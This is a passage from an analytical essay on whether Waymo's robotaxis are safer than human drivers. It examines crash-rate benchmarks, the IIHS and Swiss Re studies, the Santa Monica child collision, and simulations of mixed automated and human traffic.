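The sceptics are right about deaths, and Waymo agrees. Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, told Zipper that there isn't yet enough mileage to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. The fleet would take another eight years to reach that total at 4 million miles a week, but less than two with the 20,000 cars Waymo reportedly wants.

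Piper answers that when an outcome is too rare to count, researchers normally study a related one that is more common. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that seriously injure someone or set off an airbag than human drivers do. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, as saying that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers.

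This answer works only if fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes in ordinary cars, because passengers may not wear seat belts. The evidence is limited, but five of the 33 occupied Waymos in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had at least one unbelted person. That is enough to take Liu's worry seriously, but unbelted passengers probably don't cancel out a large fall in serious injuries. It would be surprising if cars that seriously hurt far fewer people on city streets killed as many. The inference is weaker for freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and Waymo has driven much less.

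### Which human to compare with

The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, as well as old cars that lack modern safety features. It reflects how people actually drive, rather than how well they could. Teoh and colleagues used such a benchmark and still warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe".

The choice of benchmark can matter a lot. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes in 90% of the miles, a rate one third below the average. A fleet that crashed 20% less than the average would crash 20% more than these careful drivers. A fleet that crashed 68% less than the average, as IIHS found for Waymo, would crash about half as often as they do. The 10% and 40% are invented and can't settle the matter, but they show that the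 objection is much stronger against a fleet with a small advantage than against one with a large advantage.

Nobody has compared the real crash rates of self-driving cars with those of sober, attentive drivers, because that requires knowing how many miles such people drive. The effect of older cars is easier to check. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Compared with recent models only, the figures were 86% and 90%. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the comparison with recent models still includes people who drive drunk or while texting.

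Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC argued in a report that Waymo has more serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire cars, and according to one headline, robotaxis could cause more deaths than the vehicles they would replace. Miller, who writes about transport in the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the finding. Waymo's published record comes from other cities, so differences between their streets and New York's also affect the comparison. But it is sensible to compare robotaxis with for-hire drivers. If most robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, the safety benefit depends on how safely Uber drivers drive, and the drunk drivers included in the average for human drivers would still be driving their own cars. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes.

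### What a lower average can hide

A fleet can have fewer crashes overall and still hurt people in ways that human drivers rarely would. The worst example occurred in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb. Zipper thinks a human driver would probably have stopped. Piper replies that what matters is whether mistakes that people wouldn't make outnumber the ordinary ones that the cars avoid. That is the right way to count injuries, but engineers also need to know about new kinds of failure, which a crash rate doesn't show.

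Crash data leave out dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard" and lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. In one lawsuit, a San Francisco cyclist claims that someone opened the door of a Waymo blocking a bike lane, and that a second Waymo then hit the cyclist.

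Average risk could also fall while some of it shifted from one group of people to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the margin of error ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo later counted nine crashes that injured a cyclist over more than five times the distance, where human drivers would have had about 65. If that count is right, robotaxis have not made cycling more dangerous, at least through direct collisions.

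Empty cars raise a similar problem. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the US Senate that empty cars lower the injury rate by default. In Koopman's example, a taxi that spends half its time with only a driver and half with a driver and one passenger carries an average of 1.5 people. A robotaxi on the same trips carries an average of 0.5, so we would expect a third as much harm to people inside, even if the software drives no better than the taxi driver.

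Waymo's injury crash numbers are lower partly because its cars often drive empty, with no one inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable driverless crashes were empty, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, against 55% when someone was aboard. But empty cars don't fully explain the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. It reports the same reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

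### New software and an old record

A human driver's record helps predict how they will drive next year because they will be much the same person. But Waymo changes its software often, and most of its safety research pools every version since the first driverless mile. Liu doubts that it makes sense to judge versions 1.0 to 3.0 together. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because bad software could quickly turn a safe car into "a death machine".

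Under this proposal, no version would drive far enough to show that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Suppose we restarted the count of Waymo's miles on 1 January 2026. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the next six months without a fatal crash. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 11% of the time. If the count restarted every three months, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over the miles each version drove at the fleet's present pace.

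Common crashes are more useful here. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.61 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles and its cars have 0.29. Over 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about six such crashes and the fleet about one. A release that made the cars as crash-prone as people would show up within a week or two, although some people would already have been hurt. A flaw that appears only in unusual situations could go unnoticed for much longer. Cummings has suggested that a faulty update may explain why Waymos drove past stopped school buses. The company didn't address that possibility directly, but told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing.

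Cummings has a similar worry about the people who assist the cars remotely, whose work she calls "human babysitting". She considers a safety record incomplete without information about them, because nobody outside the company knows how much they contribute. Waymo replies that the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it follows industry best practice. The audit is reassuring about how the staff work, but not about how much the cars depend on them.

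### The child in Santa Monica

On Friday, 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV.

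The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. It braked but hit the child with its front right side. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

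In its defence, Waymo said that its car braked as soon as it detected the girl and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's computer model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph (Axios, *Robot vs. human*, 2026). The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it is at 14 mph.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, thinks Waymo's model describes the wrong human driver. The modelled driver is sober and already looking at the danger, and the model starts when the danger comes into view. It leaves out what a careful driver would have done earlier, on seeing children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. He writes that a child running out from between those cars is an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He told Axios that young drivers have quicker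 reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation supports him. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to at most 6 mph, so the square fell by at least 253 (17² − 6²). A car that started braking at the same point from just under 16 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped before reaching her. This ignores her own movement, among other things, but it suggests that approaching at 15 mph, the speed limit a few car lengths back, might have prevented the crash. A human with slower reactions would have had to approach even more slowly to stop in time.

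It isn't clear how cautious the Waymo had been. Koopman contrasted a careful person with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but the NTSB later found that this car was driving 8 mph below the limit. The software may have been keeping its speed down because of the school, or the car may have been accelerating away from the corner. Cummings asked Waymo to release its video, which might have helped answer this.

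How well the car did depends on which driver it is compared with. An average driver, who is sometimes looking at a phone, might well have hit the girl harder. If Waymo's model is right, an attentive driver who arrived at the same speed would also have hit her harder. A driver who had slowed to a crawl for the school run might not have hit her at all. That last driver is the fairest comparison for a car that has just dropped someone off at a school, because the hazard was obvious and slowing down would have added a few seconds to the trip.

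Federal investigators are asking much the same thing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January covering an estimated 3,067 cars. The agency is examining whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby, how the cars should behave around schools, including their speed, and what this one did after the impact. The NTSB's report of 3 March left the probable cause open. Some critics, including labour leaders, called for Waymo's suspension, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

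### "Safer than average" and "safe enough"

Waymo accepts that these are different claims. It says on its safety page that its crash comparisons measure the effect on existing crash rates and aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. To judge that, it uses a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that a new version poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo makes this judgement before release and then checks it against crash data. This approach is sensible, but the main evidence that the cars are "safe enough" comes from a process that Waymo designs and runs.

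Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis crash by crash, regardless of the averages. He concedes this may not be best "on a purely utilitarian basis", but thinks society will demand it. A critic quoted by Schneier makes a comparison with medicine, arguing that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death in its trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, shares Slotkin's complaint about a double standard.

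Both sides have a point, because they have different decisions in mind. If a city is deciding whether to allow robotaxis, total harm is the better guide, and one bad crash shouldn't outweigh many avoided ones. But once the cars are on the road, a good average is no reason to leave a known fault unfixed. If Waymo's cars drive too fast past schools at drop-off time, the company can slow them down there and still prevent just as many crashes elsewhere.

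## The case that human drivers limit the gain until most cars are automated

The calculation that a 30% automated share could prevent 45% of two-vehicle fatal crashes assumes that people drive around robotaxis as they do around each other. Some traffic engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines, doubt this. They accept that a fully automated road might be very safe, but they expect human drivers to limit the gain until most cars are automated, and some think safety could get worse before it improves.

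Sivak and Schoettle (2015), of the University of Michigan, made an early version of this case in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles*. They wrote that safety "might actually worsen" during the transition, at least for conventional vehicles, and that the transition would last decades. The average American car was then 11.4 years old, and about 13% of light trucks were still on the road 25 years after being sold. Driverless Future's *Accident rates of self-driving cars* argued that the paper's conclusions offer little insight to a careful reader and raise doubts in a casual one. The criticism is fair, since almost no result could contradict the claim that safety "might" worsen.

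Researchers have since refined the case into four more specific claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that people break rules in ways that software predicts badly. The second is that cars that drive cautiously and follow the rules literally surprise the drivers behind them. The third is that people learn to take advantage of cars that always give way. The fourth is that the largest benefits require nearly every car to take part, because they come from cars communicating, keeping short gaps and crossing junctions without signals.

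### Rule-breaking and surprise

Experienced drivers have learned to predict what other people will do from years of watching them. Sivak and Schoettle argued that programmers may never capture all of this knowledge, and that a self-driving car's fast reactions and constant attention might not make up for the gap. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026) searched the federal crash reports for "edge cases", or rare crashes unlike the rest. These involved strange behaviour by the other party, people on foot or bicycles, and oddities in the road more often than other crashes did. That is partly true by definition, because edge cases are unusual. The finding suggests where the software has trouble, but doesn't show how much harm results.

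Self-driving cars may also surprise the people around them. A robotaxi that stops fully at a stop sign and then waits for a wide gap breaks no rule, but the driver behind may expect it to go and look away to check for cross traffic. Drivers also use eye contact to settle who goes first, which is impossible with an empty seat. These surprises would most likely show up in rear-end crashes. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulator study in which drivers seemed to leave shorter gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. If people do this on real roads, they will have less time to react when a robotaxi brakes for something they didn't expect.

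### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The table below shows the reasoning with invented numbers. Each cell gives the seconds lost by the pedestrian and then by the car, and a collision counts as a million seconds.

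| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, 5 | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |

A pedestrian is better off crossing if the car will stop and waiting if it won't, but usually doesn't know which it will do. If the chance that the car drives on is *p*, the pedestrian loses an average of *p* × 1,000,000 seconds by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting. Crossing is therefore better only if *p* is below one in 200,000.

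Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, even where they have the right of way, because some drivers are drunk or looking at a phone. With a driverless car that always stops when it can, *p* is close to zero and crossing first is always the better choice. Millard-Ball's earlier summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds that the car must have enough distance to brake. The same logic applies to cyclists who ride in the middle of the lane and to drivers who cut in. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Michieli and Badia used similar models to study whether people could dominate cars programmed to avoid accidents, and suggested that cities may need new traffic rules.

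Much of this argument is about delay rather than injury, because a pedestrian is unhurt as long as the car stops in time. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares a ride through a city of self-driving cars to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", but also thinks such cars could encourage cities to build streets for walking. People could be hurt if a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, if the driver behind a robotaxi fails to brake, or if someone mistakes a human-driven car for an automated one.

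Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as the game predicts. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a real but very slow vehicle, while a passenger held a switch that could stop it. The passenger had to use the switch three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that protection.

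*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) describes a larger test, in which 36 people drove a simulator among defensive automated cars that made up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The researchers recorded how often people turned left without yielding and how much room they left when changing lanes. As the automated share rose, aggressive drivers took more advantage of the automated cars in both situations. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers behaved the same throughout.

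Chen and colleagues found no such adaptation among 63 drivers on a simulated motorway, where automated trucks made up 20% to 80% of the other vehicles. Drivers spent less time following closely as the share of trucks rose, but only because they were behind trucks more often and kept further back from them at every share. The two results are compatible, because following a truck doesn't involve the contest over who goes first that arises in a left turn across another car's path.

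The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that Millard-Ball's argument assumes people can tell which cars are automated. Even a little doubt would restore deterrence, because people would have to treat every car as if a person were driving. This offers little protection at present, because a robotaxi's sensors make it easy to recognise.

Soni and Fox instead programmed their vehicle so that it was never certain to give way. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the encounters where the two were on course to collide. The researchers suggest that the threat need not be an actual collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close. The pedestrians behaved as if a "collision" were no worse than losing three seconds, so they were probably avoiding discomfort rather than injury, which is unsurprising when the vehicle moves at 0.2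 metres per second. A company could hardly defend a taxi that accepts even a tiny chance of hitting someone on purpose, but it could let the car edge forward slowly. Millard-Ball's other options include fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter policing of jaywalkers, which would keep cars moving but make walking worse.

### Near-crashes at different automated shares

No city has a high share of automated cars yet, so researchers study the question in simulations. They give each simulated vehicle rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes, then count near-crashes, which they call conflicts. They usually record a conflict when the time-to-collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, falls below 1.5 seconds.

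Sadid and Antoniou (2024) report in *A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks* that most earlier simulations found that safety improved as the automated share grew. In their own simulation, of central Munich in the morning peak, safety fell at first. The simulated human drivers followed a standard model that the researchers had fitted to real traffic. The automated cars used settings that an algorithm had chosen for safe and efficient driving. The table shows the average number of near-crashes over 12 runs, with three thresholds for counting a near-crash when the following vehicle is automated. The threshold is always 1.5 seconds when the follower is a human driver.

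| Automated share | Threshold 1.5 s | Threshold 1.0 s | Threshold 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,455 | 16,455 | 16,455 |
| 40% | 27,661 | 16,832 | 15,038 |
| 80% | 17,985 | 9,600 | 6,521 |
| 100% | 12,413 | 5,704 | 2,648 |

With the usual threshold, near-crashes were 35% higher when 20% of cars were automated and 68% higher at 40%. They did not fall below the starting level until the share was between 80% and 100%. Lower thresholds account for software's ability to react faster than people, which makes the same short gap less dangerous. At 1.0 second the rise almost disappears, and at 0.75 seconds there is none at the shares shown. The finding that mixed traffic is more dangerous therefore depends heavily on what counts as a near-crash. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) reports the 25% fall at full automation but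 leaves out the rise before it.

Some simple arithmetic shows when a dip should occur. Suppose that vehicles meet at random. Let *h* be the number of crashes (or near-crashes) if every encounter is between two human drivers, *a* the number if every encounter is between two automated cars, and *m* the number if every encounter is between one of each. At an automated share of *s*, the total is

(1 − *s*)²*h* + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*m* + *s*²*a*.

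When *s* is small, the total rises with *s* if an encounter between a human driver and an automated car is riskier than one between two human drivers (*m* > *h*), and falls if it is less risky. The optimistic calculation based on Waymo's Chandler simulations implies that *m* is about 0.14 times *h*. In Munich at a 40% share, *m* was about 1.8 times *h*.

Human drivers don't explain the whole rise in Munich, because the automated cars were also getting too close to each other. If cars mixed at random, about 16% of encounters at that share would be between two automated cars. Based on the result at full automation, these encounters should have produced about 2,000 near-crashes, but they produced 7,214.

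Yang, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing Autonomous Taxi Deployment for Safety at Skewed Intersections*, show how much a simulation's results depend on how the robotaxis are assumed to drive. They simulated a skewed junction in Nanjing during the afternoon peak, with robotaxis making up roughly 30% to 90% of traffic, and tested four robotaxi driving styles alongside the same simulated human drivers. Two cautious styles kept 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, one based on ordinary drivers kept 0.9 seconds, as the simulated humans did, and the most assertive kept 0.6. As the share of robotaxis rose, near-crashes during lane changes became more common under both cautious styles and less common under the other two.

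The junction's layout also changed the result. Near-crashes between vehicles on crossing paths were worst at middle shares of automated cars in the Nanjing junction, but lowest at shares of 40% to 60% in an idealised symmetrical one. Yang and colleagues conclude that 50% to 70% is the safest share for asymmetrical junctions. That conclusion is doubtful because in places they treat a shorter time-to-collision as safer, when it is usually read as more dangerous.

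Other recent simulations found no dip:

- Ahnan and Yun (2025), in *Dynamic Examination of Traffic and Safety Flow*, modelled cautious automated cars on a toll road in Jakarta. Near-crashes fell as the share rose, especially severe rear-end ones, though those from lane changes fell less regularly.
- *Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems*, from 2025, modelled a highway with communicating automated cars at shares from 0% to 60%. Near-crashes became less frequent as the share grew.
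- *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) modelled communicating cars at a junction. Safety violations were 9.3% lower than with human drivers alone at a share of 20%, 13.0% lower at 40% and about 11% lower at 60%, and no higher share did better than 40%. The results at 40% varied so much between runs that the differences between shares mean little.

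The steady gains on the highway and the toll road make sense, since neither has the crossing traffic of a city junction. *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management*, a 2025 simulation study, describes a similar pattern in its summary of earlier research, where trends were inconsistent between road segments but risk clearly fell when a high share of cars were automated.

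Simulations of this kind are little help in judging whether automated cars will surprise human drivers or be exploited by them. Chen and colleagues point out that these simulations commonly give all human drivers the same fixed rules, whatever kind of vehicle is in front. A simulated driver who doesn't know which cars are automated can't learn to push in front of them. The dip in Munich came from the combination of different gaps and speeds, so a real city could do better or worse.

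Today's crash records are more direct evidence about *m*, because nearly every vehicle a robotaxi meets has a human driver. If Waymo's cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, as IIHS found, *m* is roughly a third of *h* for that fleet. This is good evidence against an early dip in safety, though it would be weaker if robotaxis often caused crashes between other vehicles without being hit themselves, or if people became bolder after several years around them.

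### Whether a few cars can calm the rest

Automated cars could also make human drivers safer well before most cars are automated. On a street with one lane in each direction, an automated car that keeps to the speed limit holds everyone behind it to the limit too. If a share *s* of cars is automated and cars mix at random, the chance that at least one of the ten cars ahead is automated is 1 − (1 − *s*)^10, which is 40% when *s* is 5% and 89% when *s* is 20%.

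The best evidence that automated cars calm the traffic around them concerns traffic jams. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) cites experiments in which automated cars damped stop-and-go waves, where one driver brakes and those behind have to brake in turn. Automated cars needed to make up only about 5% of the traffic if they were evenly spaced, but more may be needed if they are not. Smoother traffic should mean fewer rear-end crashes, but the researchers controlled the cars as a group to stabilise the flow, and robotaxis looking for passengers don't drive that way.

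Results from traffic models are mixed. In *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026), variability in traffic flow rose very slightly as automated cars joined a line of vehicles, then fell by about 30%. According to *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), selfish human driving may cancel out the influence of automated cars when few cars are automated. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found that the effect also depends on speed and on whether automated cars travel in clusters.

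On roads with several lanes, law-abiding automated cars could at first make traffic less safe. If a share *s* of cars are automated and travel at one speed, and everyone else drives faster by *d*, the variance of speeds is *s*(1 − *s*)*d*², which grows until half the cars are automated. In the Munich simulation, more variation in speed went with more near-crashes. A few automated cars might therefore slow traffic on a narrow street but cause more overtaking on a wide road where most people speed. In the Jakarta simulation, however, average speeds and near-crashes both fell at higher shares of automated cars.

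### Communication, dedicated lanes and external signals

Cars that warn each other by radio could respond to braking that their own sensors can't detect. But a warning works only if both cars have the equipment. If a share *s* of cars has it, the chance that two cars chosen at random both have it is *s*², which is 1% at a share of 10% and 25% at a share of 50%.

Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated emergency braking on a highway where human drivers received warnings from sensors, radio or both. Collisions halved when about 66% of vehicles had sensors, 55% had radio, or 45% had both, so halving them did not require equipping nearly every car. But the researchers assumed that a warning cuts a driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 0.75, which shortens the stopping distance by about 63 metres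 at 130 km/h and accounts for much of the benefit. They also cite a 2018 study of junctions, where collisions fell by more than 20% only when every vehicle had radio.

Short gaps and junctions without signals are mainly ways to move more traffic. In *MIXSim* (2026), a simulated junction took 20 minutes to clear its queue with human drivers, but less than four minutes when at least half the cars were automated and communicating. The queue cleared faster because the model assumes that such cars leave shorter gaps, which also reduce the margin for error.

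Removing signals from junctions may not require every car to be automated, even though human drivers can't negotiate a crossing slot by radio. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a network of 14 junctions in mixed traffic, and collisions generally became less common as more of the junctions lost their signals. The result may not hold on real streets, so removing signals there on the evidence of a simulation alone would be risky.

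Dedicated lanes would keep automated and human-driven vehicles apart. Chen and colleagues tested three layouts near motorway ramps and found no detectable effect on safety margins, rear-end near-crashes or travel time compared with having no dedicated lane. Each group had only 15 to 17 university students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Other research they review suggests that dedicated lanes become worthwhile only as the share of automated vehicles grows. Such lanes would also do little for robotaxis in cities, which have to cross the paths of pedestrians and cyclists to pick up passengers at the kerb.

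External signals, such as a light that shows a pedestrian the car has detected them, could partly replace eye contact. They should reduce surprise, but if crossing is a game of chicken, a light that confirms the car will stop also removes the doubt that made people wait. Companies could avoid some of this problem by signalling the car's next move, such as pulling over or setting off, without indicating that it will give way.

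## Whether robotaxis crash less than human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers using real crashes instead of simulations. Waymo's staff have compared the company's crash reports with local police files, IIHS has sorted federal crash reports by hand, and the insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to count liability claims. All three found that the cars crash much less than people do on city streets. They differ on how much less, partly because they count different things and use different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below one human benchmark and 47% below another.

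### Waymo's comparison with local drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles (about 3 versus about 58). It also counted 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 versus about 1,024) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (about 80 versus about 437).

The company builds its human benchmark in four steps:

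1. Take the crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates, and official estimates of how many miles people drove there.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, in both the crashes and the miles.
3. Weight each part of the county by how much Waymo drives there.
4. For injury crashes only, divide the rate by 0.68 to correct for the 32% that go unreported.

The second step, leaving out freeways, raises the human crash rate because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), the Waymo paper that set out these benchmarks, found that nationally, passenger vehicles' rate of police-reported crashes was 19% higher on surface streets than on all roads. In San Francisco it was 33% higher. Waymo's figures cover driving on surface streets, so including freeways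 in the human rate would make the comparison unfair to the company.

The third step adjusts for the time robotaxis spend in busy districts. The benchmark is an average of the human crash rates in each area, weighted by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown, so that their average is 3.6. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a rate of 7.6, because that is how often human drivers would crash on the same mix of streets.

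Waymo can make this adjustment for place but not for time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. But the cars may also drive less well in the dark, and nobody has published the mileage that would show which is true.

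Without the fourth step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags, so those two results don't depend on the 32% estimate.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
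| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's own injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. So the differences between cities in the "fewer injury crashes" column come mostly from the benchmark. San Francisco has a large effect on the total because it accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

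Airbag crashes are a better basis for comparing cities because the human benchmark for them varies less, from 1.23 to 2.77 per million miles, and depends less on whether drivers report minor injuries to the police. Waymo's rate is at least 77% below the benchmark in every city. For crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed, it is 95% below the benchmark overall.

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is the most striking result but the least precise, because it is based on only three crashes. The margin of error runs from about 85% to 99% fewer. Waymo confirms each serious injury from a police report and marks the crash as "unknown" if it doesn't have the report by publication, so some recent crashes could be missing. Even five missing crashes would lower the reduction only to 86%.

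The benchmark for serious injuries may also be too low. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco health department study that compared hospital records with police files and found no police report for about 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of the pedestrians and 33% of the cyclists. Waymo's benchmark leaves such people out, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

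Scanlon and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a fleet with a tenth of the human rate of serious-injury crashes would have to drive about 56 million miles before the difference was statistically significant. Waymo has driven almost five times that distance.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which the doctors' open letter relied on, divided crashes into 11 types. By the same method, the robotaxis had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions up to June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had two injury crashes involving a single vehicle instead of an expected 72, and seven involving a pedestrian instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes (88 instead of 169), where the robotaxi is often the vehicle that is hit.

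### The IIHS count

Teoh and colleagues' study for IIHS is the most useful check on these figures, because the researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count and did not adjust the human benchmark to match Waymo's routes or to account for unreported crashes. For the benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage for whole urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. They included all vehicle types, though passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles.

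They judged 159 (22%) of their 736 robotaxi incidents to be police-reportable. Those incidents involved 64 driverless Waymos. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles in total, so their rate was 1.28 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. For crashes with an injury, the rate was 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a difference of 81%.

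| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had too few crashes in Austin for the result there (4% higher in IIHS's press release) to mean much. It had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than theirs, and with one more, 55% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own figures, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

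The overall figure compares a fleet that drove mostly in Phoenix with human drivers who drove mostly elsewhere. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84, but the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

San Francisco's 35% needs more explanation because Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that the figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and there is good evidence for this. California's police forces must report injury crashes to the state database, but some report only some of their damage-only crashes, or none. Scanlon and colleagues suspected that many damage-only crashes were missing from San Francisco's record. In the IIHS data, 53% of the city's human crashes involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles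 and 29% in Phoenix.

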